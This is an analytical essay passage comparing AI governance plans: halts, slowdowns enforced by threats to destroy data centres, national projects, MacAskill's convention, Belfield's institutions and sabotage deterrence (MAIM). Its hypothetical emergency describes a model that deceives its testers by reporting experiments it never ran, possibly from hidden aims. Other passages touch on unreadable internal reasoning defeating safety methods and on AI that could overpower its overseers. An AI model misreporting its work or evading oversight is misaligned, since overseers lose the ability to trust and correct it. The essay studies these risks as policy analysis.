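A government that discovered the breach immediately would still have to destroy the compute quickly. The offender might already have disabled the off-switches, and could fly in troops to defend the buildings. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres and from the countries that host them. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, China might be able to reach some European data centres that the United States could not, so the United States would have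 to trust China to destroy them. China and Europe could then run an intelligence explosion together that the United States could not stop.

Kokotajlo agrees that governments would quarrel over who could destroy what. He wants the major powers to have that ability, but probably not North Korea. He isn't very worried about these negotiations, though he thinks they could quite plausibly fail.

Davidson is most concerned that a government able to destroy its rival's compute would choose not to. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, and it would also discourage enforcement of Plan A. If the United States broke the deal, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would then lose its own. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and the United States would do the same to China's. By the late 2030s, these factories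 and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls as a small example of the pressure a government would face.

Destruction could also leave China further behind the United States. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and other countries 45%. Each would also keep some older compute in storage, safe from destruction, in the proportions that existed before the deal. If only that reserve survived, China's compute would fall from more than half of the United States' total to a tenth.

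Kokotajlo replies that the cost ought to be enormous, since otherwise governments might destroy each other's data centres over a tariff. They would use the threat only against something worse, and settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. Let p be the chance that the rival's project leads to disaster, L the loss from that disaster, and E the cost of carrying out the threat. If destruction would remove the danger, a government should choose it when

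p × L > E

If E is a twentieth of L, the government should act once it thinks disaster is more than 5% likely. If E doubles because the economy has come to depend more on AI, that threshold rises to 10%. The government's threat to act therefore becomes less credible while the overhang grows.

Kokotajlo acknowledges a government might call the others' bluff. In his example, a new president points to real progress in alignment and lets American companies proceed, while other countries are uneasy but not frightened enough to wreck their economies. He thinks this would still be better than the present course, because the world would have gained several years and other governments would have judged the danger moderate. But he says his greatest concern is officials approving something that is in fact very dangerous, in which case their reluctance to act would not be evidence of safety.

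Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. The proposal also requires AI that people can trust with such a decision, and the delay was supposed to give them time to develop it.

### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

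A slowdown could avoid most of the overhang by limiting chips instead. Davidson leans towards starting with a ban on new data centres and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly. If the agreement failed, anyone who wanted far more compute would first have to spend a long time building it. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion favours a similar plan, which would tightly limit the supply of chips but not try to stop better algorithms. The participant estimates that in many cases this alone would gain 15–30 years.

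The main drawback is that progress from better algorithms may be more dangerous than progress from more chips. A larger model of a familiar kind can keep reasoning in readable text, whereas a smaller model might match its performance by reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. Kokotajlo suspects that misalignment comes mostly from such design changes, because they can break the safety methods people rely on. Plentiful chips would also make a safe but inefficient design more practical. If readable reasoning needed ten times as much compute, a world still building data centres could supply the extra compute in a year or two, while one with a fixed supply would have to accept a tenth of the output.

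Algorithms are also harder to control. They leak easily to covert projects, though Davidson would reduce this risk by favouring methods that work only on very large clusters or specialised hardware. A reader of Forethought's newsletter adds that algorithmic progress is less predictable, since someone might invent an AI system that learns continuously from very little data. Governments would find it harder to agree on which research to allow than on how many chips to permit.

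Davidson defends limiting chips first, arguing that it would be easier to change course later. If the algorithms proved too dangerous, governments could stop them and bring more chips into use, though this would take a while. But if governments had spent a decade building data centres and then found that they couldn't reliably destroy them, they would have to persuade the owners to give up hugely valuable property. Kokotajlo answers that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Both kinds of progress are hard to reverse, because governments may be unwilling to destroy chips and are unable to erase ideas.

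Davidson is not sure which approach is safer, and Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable. The choice depends heavily on whether the threat to destroy data centres is believable. If it is, Plan A offers the benefits of abundant compute, and most of that compute can be given up in an emergency. If it isn't, Plan A is not reversible as claimed, and limiting chips looks better despite the risk from new designs.

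### How beliefs lead to different policies

Supporters of a halt, a slowdown or neither disagree mainly about how long an agreement would last and how hard alignment is, including whether stronger AI would help with it.

| | Agreements can last for decades | Agreements last only a few years |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment needs decades of work, and stronger AI would not help much | Halt | Halt with limits on chips, though it would probably end too soon |
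| Alignment needs years of work with stronger AI | Halt and slowdown are close | Slowdown |
| Ordinary development will solve alignment in time | Neither | Neither |

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might favour a halt if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades. But he would want something faster than Plan A if even a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese government not to take over the world.

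Some people reject both a halt and a slowdown because they don't think superintelligence is coming soon, or don't think it would be so powerful. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the writer Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible and sees a deep divide between people who think superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and those, like him, who don't. Someone who agrees with Lee has little reason to support either policy, whatever they think of treaties.

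The hardest case is if alignment takes decades and agreements last only a few years, because neither policy gains enough time. A halt that also limited chip production would at least not speed up the later race. Plan A might leave people with better safety methods but a much faster race. If it broke down in 2033 and nobody destroyed the new data centres, the previous three years of alignment work would have to make up for having two weeks to a month of warning instead of a year.

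## One emergency under each arrangement, and how the approaches combine

A few weeks' warning helps only if the people who get it can act on it. In a hypothetical emergency, an American company finishes training a model, and within a week its testers find that it can do nearly all of the company's AI research. It also sometimes deceives them, for example by describing the results of experiments it never ran. The testers can't tell whether this is a bad habit left over from training or a sign of hidden aims. The nearest American rival is two months behind, and the nearest Chinese rival is nine months behind.

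### The same discovery under four arrangements

Suppose first that the United States has merged its AI companies into a national project, one form of single controller. The testers tell the project's director, who tells the president. These two could cut off the model's chips the same day, and with no domestic rival they could spend up to nine months finding out why it lies. But if they chose to continue, no other company could stop them, and few outsiders would know about the problem. Chinese officials would learn of it only from spies, and might then try to steal the model, sabotage the project or speed up their own. The project's leaders would gain the most power, because they would have a vast number of AI researchers and the chips to run them, and they would still have the model even if they paused.

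An international version like MacAskill's would spread that power among several governments and might give each a kill switch. The switches would help only if someone told those governments about the deception.

A halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose is meant to prevent the model from existing, but an approved training run below the limit might still produce it by using a method that worked far better than expected. American and Chinese inspectors would have been monitoring the run, so both governments would probably learn of the problem within days. The international technical body could stop the run unless one of the two governments vetoed the order. The agreement would also forbid the company to use the model for AI research, which the model does very well.

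The outcome would be worse if the company had trained the model secretly. Its staff would have broken the law and have a strong reason to keep quiet, so discovery might depend on a whistleblower or an intelligence agency. China could then demand an explanation, seek sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the data centre. If nobody found out, the company could gain a very large lead, because everyone else would not be advancing.

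Under a slowdown like Plan A, outsiders could have tested the partly trained model, so journalists, rival companies and both governments might learn of the deception almost as soon as the company's managers did. If the model exceeded the shared ceiling, either government could object to its use. If it didn't, the governments might disagree about how much deception was tolerable, and Plan A has no procedure for settling that. Rivals could look for the same fault in their own models, but they could also copy the published method and build the same system. Under a weaker slowdown, such as Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute, an auditor would see how many chips the company used for research but might never learn of the deception.

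A shared safety institute would learn of the deception only if the company asked for help or the law required disclosure. It might understand the problem better than anyone, having seen similar behaviour in other developers' models, and it could give every developer a test for it. But it could not make anyone stop, so the company would have to choose between investigating and staying ahead of its American rival, which would still be two months behind.

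| Arrangement | Who learns of it? | Who can stop it? | What can rivals do? | Who gains power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single controller (a national project) | The project's leaders and the president | The same people | Spy, steal, sabotage or speed up | Whoever runs the project |
| Halt | Both governments, unless the training was secret | The technical body, barring a veto, or the home government | Demand an explanation, seek sanctions, attack as a last resort | Nobody gains the model's power if the halt holds; otherwise, the cheater |
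| Slowdown (Plan A) | Almost everyone | The company or its government; both governments if they agree | Check their own models, copy the method, threaten data centres | Mainly the two governments that set the ceiling |
| Shared safety institute | The company, and the institute if it has access | The company, or its government under ordinary law | Carry on, and use the institute's tests | The company |

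The national project could act fastest, but only if a few people wanted to. Plan A would make the deception hardest to hide, but it would also spread the method during a crisis. A safety institute could supply the understanding that all the others might lack, so there is good reason to combine it with an arrangement that has the authority to stop a company.

### Belfield's four institutions

Some published plans already combine these approaches. MAGIC, for instance, pairs a monopoly for one consortium with a moratorium for everyone else. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more gradual mixture of four institutions.

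It starts with national regulation. Companies would notify their government before any training run above a threshold, initially 10²⁶ FLOP, which governments would raise over time. Companies might later need approval for each run. Independent testers would examine models during training, and regulators could block their release. An International AI Agency would then develop common standards and check that companies and countries met them. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would also help members benefit from the technology.

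Access to chips would be the incentive to take part. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Belfield expects this to work because stockpiled chips would soon be outdated. The agreement would begin with a registry, requiring reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The next phase would add random audits and a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. Security features in the chips would follow, and members would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme only in the final phase.

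In the hypothetical emergency, the American regulator would have known about the training run before it began, and testers might have noticed the deception halfway through. The regulator could then have intervened without owning a laboratory or controlling every chip.

The fourth institution would concentrate much more power. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would build frontier models together, in a partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. They would start with a pilot and decide separately whether to build each larger cluster. If all went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers could join it or work with smaller models. Belfield acknowledges that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

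Belfield ranks the allied partnership above a private or purely national project on safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. Its ranking on misuse depends on the allies' ability to object or leave, since the US government would probably make the decisions and only notify or consult them. That ability would protect much less against misuse once the partnership had AI that could overpower its former members.

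The package also does little to end the race with China. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, and he would exclude China from the partnership for fear of espionage. The chip agreement would offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips, but China would have some reason to doubt the offer because the partnership would try to keep it away from the frontier.

### A convention at the last useful moment

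MacAskill proposes that governments agree now on when to negotiate and settle most of the substance later. Under his plan, which Forethought published in January 2026 as *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a panel of experts would use benchmarks and economic data to announce when an intelligence explosion was about to begin. The United States would promise in advance to respond to that announcement by pausing frontier development for a month and hosting a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights.

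The delegates would draft treaties on AI and on everything it was about to disrupt, from resources in space to the rights of digital minds. They would also have to decide how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably still have the final say, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

The timing is the most attractive part of the plan. The convention would meet late enough for the danger to be obvious and for AI to help with the drafting, but early enough for other countries to have some bargaining power. They could, for example, withhold equipment the United States needed. A month's delay would also matter little to a country with a long lead. In the hypothetical case, the United States would still be about eight months ahead even if China ignored the invitation.

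Choosing the right moment would be hard. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for automated research would work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A benchmark is easy to check but may measure the wrong thing. A panel can use its judgement, but its members may disagree, and its evidence might be as ambiguous as what METR found at Anthropic. The panel would also need to be told about a discovery like the one in the hypothetical case, so the plan would work better with Belfield's reporting rules.

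A reader of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that governments might neglect gradual dangers while waiting for an explosion that never came. The same reader added that scepticism could be an advantage, because governments that expected never to have to keep their promises might promise more.

The treaties might not last either, because the United States could soon become strong enough to ignore them. MacAskill replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that the convention could require further development to happen in an international project. The first is only a hope, and the second would require a far greater sacrifice from the United States than a month's pause, which would make the plan much less feasible. The delegates would also arrive too late if the explosion took only days, although governments could arrange for the pause to start automatically.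 MacAskill considers such speed very unlikely.

### Four paths compared

Both plans assume that governments will cooperate to some extent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four paths the world might take, with and without cooperation. Barnett and Scher prefer the one MIRI still recommends, an "off switch" for AI followed by a halt. The other three are an American national project that races for dominance, a light-touch path on which companies continue much as they do now, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI.

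| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Here, lock-in means that the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent dictatorship. The ratings come from Barnett and Scher, two MIRI researchers who favour a halt, and assume that the halt works. A halt that failed because of secret training, as in the hypothetical case, would deserve worse ratings. Yet Barnett and Scher give even a successful halt only a medium rating on lock-in, no better than the light-touch path. They accept that governments might abuse an off switch, and hope that careful design and joint enforcement would reduce the danger.

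They also think one path can lead to another. They don't expect the light-touch path to last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces. A national project might discover that its strategy was too dangerous and seek a halt. States that threatened sabotage might accept inspections to avoid attacking by mistake, and so end up with something like an off switch.

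This is why Barnett and Scher would build the means to halt AI development before governments agree that they want a halt. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy could still want the ability to shut down a terrorist's AI project. But governments would then have a powerful tool without having agreed on its purpose, so they would need to set legal limits on its use at the same time.

### Sabotage instead of agreement

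The best-known case for the fourth path rejects both a moratorium and a monopoly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They argue that a monopoly would also fail because China would try to disable a US superintelligence project before it was completed. China would be at the mercy of the United States if the project succeeded, and in danger if the project lost control of its AI. The United States would likewise try to disable a Chinese project.

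Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It might then secretly corrupt a training run, so that the finished model performed badly and the developers blamed ordinary bugs. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the cooling or power systems, and then bomb the data centre. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying for dominance, even without a treaty.

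The main objection is that neither side can see the other's AI progress well enough to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that states can see chips and data centres but not new algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, although they had been watching China's AI industry for years. A state might miss a real breakthrough, or it might mistake a new cloud-computing service for a bid for superintelligence and start a war.

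In the hypothetical emergency, the data centre looks the same from above on the day the testers make their discovery as it did the week before. China could learn of the danger from a spy inside the company, but a spy might exaggerate or know only some of the facts.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states announce a policy of sabotage. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line, and expect most paths from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold.

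A race would be dangerous even without a policy of striking first, but declaring one gives officials a plan to follow when the evidence is poor and a reason to fear that the other side is about to follow its own plan. The comparison to power grids is also weaker than it seems, because automated research, unlike a blackout, is not obvious.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and superintelligence will probably arrive in many small, uneven steps, none of which would obviously justify a war. Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, and harden and disperse their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting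 Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable.

Deterrence might still gain time. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum predict that better hardware and algorithms would make such a standoff temporary and that it could well escalate, but that it would give researchers more time to work on safety. Deterrence would work best with inspectors who could tell each side what the other was doing, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to admit inspectors. Once they are in place, deterrence looks much less like an alternative to agreement. MIRI's halt and Plan A both rely on the threat of destroying data centres to enforce their rules.

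### Which steps to take first

People who disagree about these approaches can still agree on some early steps, most clearly a chip registry. A controller needs one to ration chips, and inspectors need one to enforce a halt or check a slowdown. A shared safety project needs it least, but could use it to find out which developers have enough compute to be worth studying.

A registry becomes more useful the earlier it starts. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the registry covers only new chips, the share it misses after t years is

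U = 1 / 2.6ᵗ

or 38% after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. On the earlier estimate of the world's stock, a registry that began now would leave about 48 million H100-equivalents to trace by other means. If it began a year from now, it would leave about 125 million.

Several other measures are nearly as widely useful:

- Companies report dangerous discoveries to their government, and the law protects employees who do so.
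- Governments rehearse what they would do in an emergency, including whom to call in Beijing or Washington.
- Researchers from several countries develop tests for deception and methods of verification.

All of these would help in the hypothetical case under any of the four arrangements. They overlap with the early stages of MIRI's plan for reaching a halt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recommends that the United States improve safety both alone and with others, so it need not wait for China before starting.

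Even these steps are not neutral, because a government that wanted to seize the chips would also need a registry first. That is a reason to pass a law limiting what officials may do with the registry before giving it to them.

Other steps make some approaches harder. Better protection for model weights helps prevent theft under every arrangement, but Barnett and Scher note that deterrence works only if rivals can still see into each other's projects. Mazarr's proposal to hide and disperse parts of the AI industry would protect it from attack but make its chips harder for inspectors to count, which would weaken a future halt or slowdown. Publishing research methods, as Plan A requires, can't be undone, and whoever enforces a later halt would have more people to watch.

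A monopoly is probably the hardest step to reverse. Announcing a national project to win a race with China might start that race, since Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Within a few years, competing companies would have lost their best researchers and their supply of new chips to the project. To restore competition, the project's leaders would have to give both back and hand over technology that might by then enable them to refuse. Belfield's order of steps at least postpones the decision to create a monopoly until after a pilot, when governments could still choose not to merge the other companies into the project.
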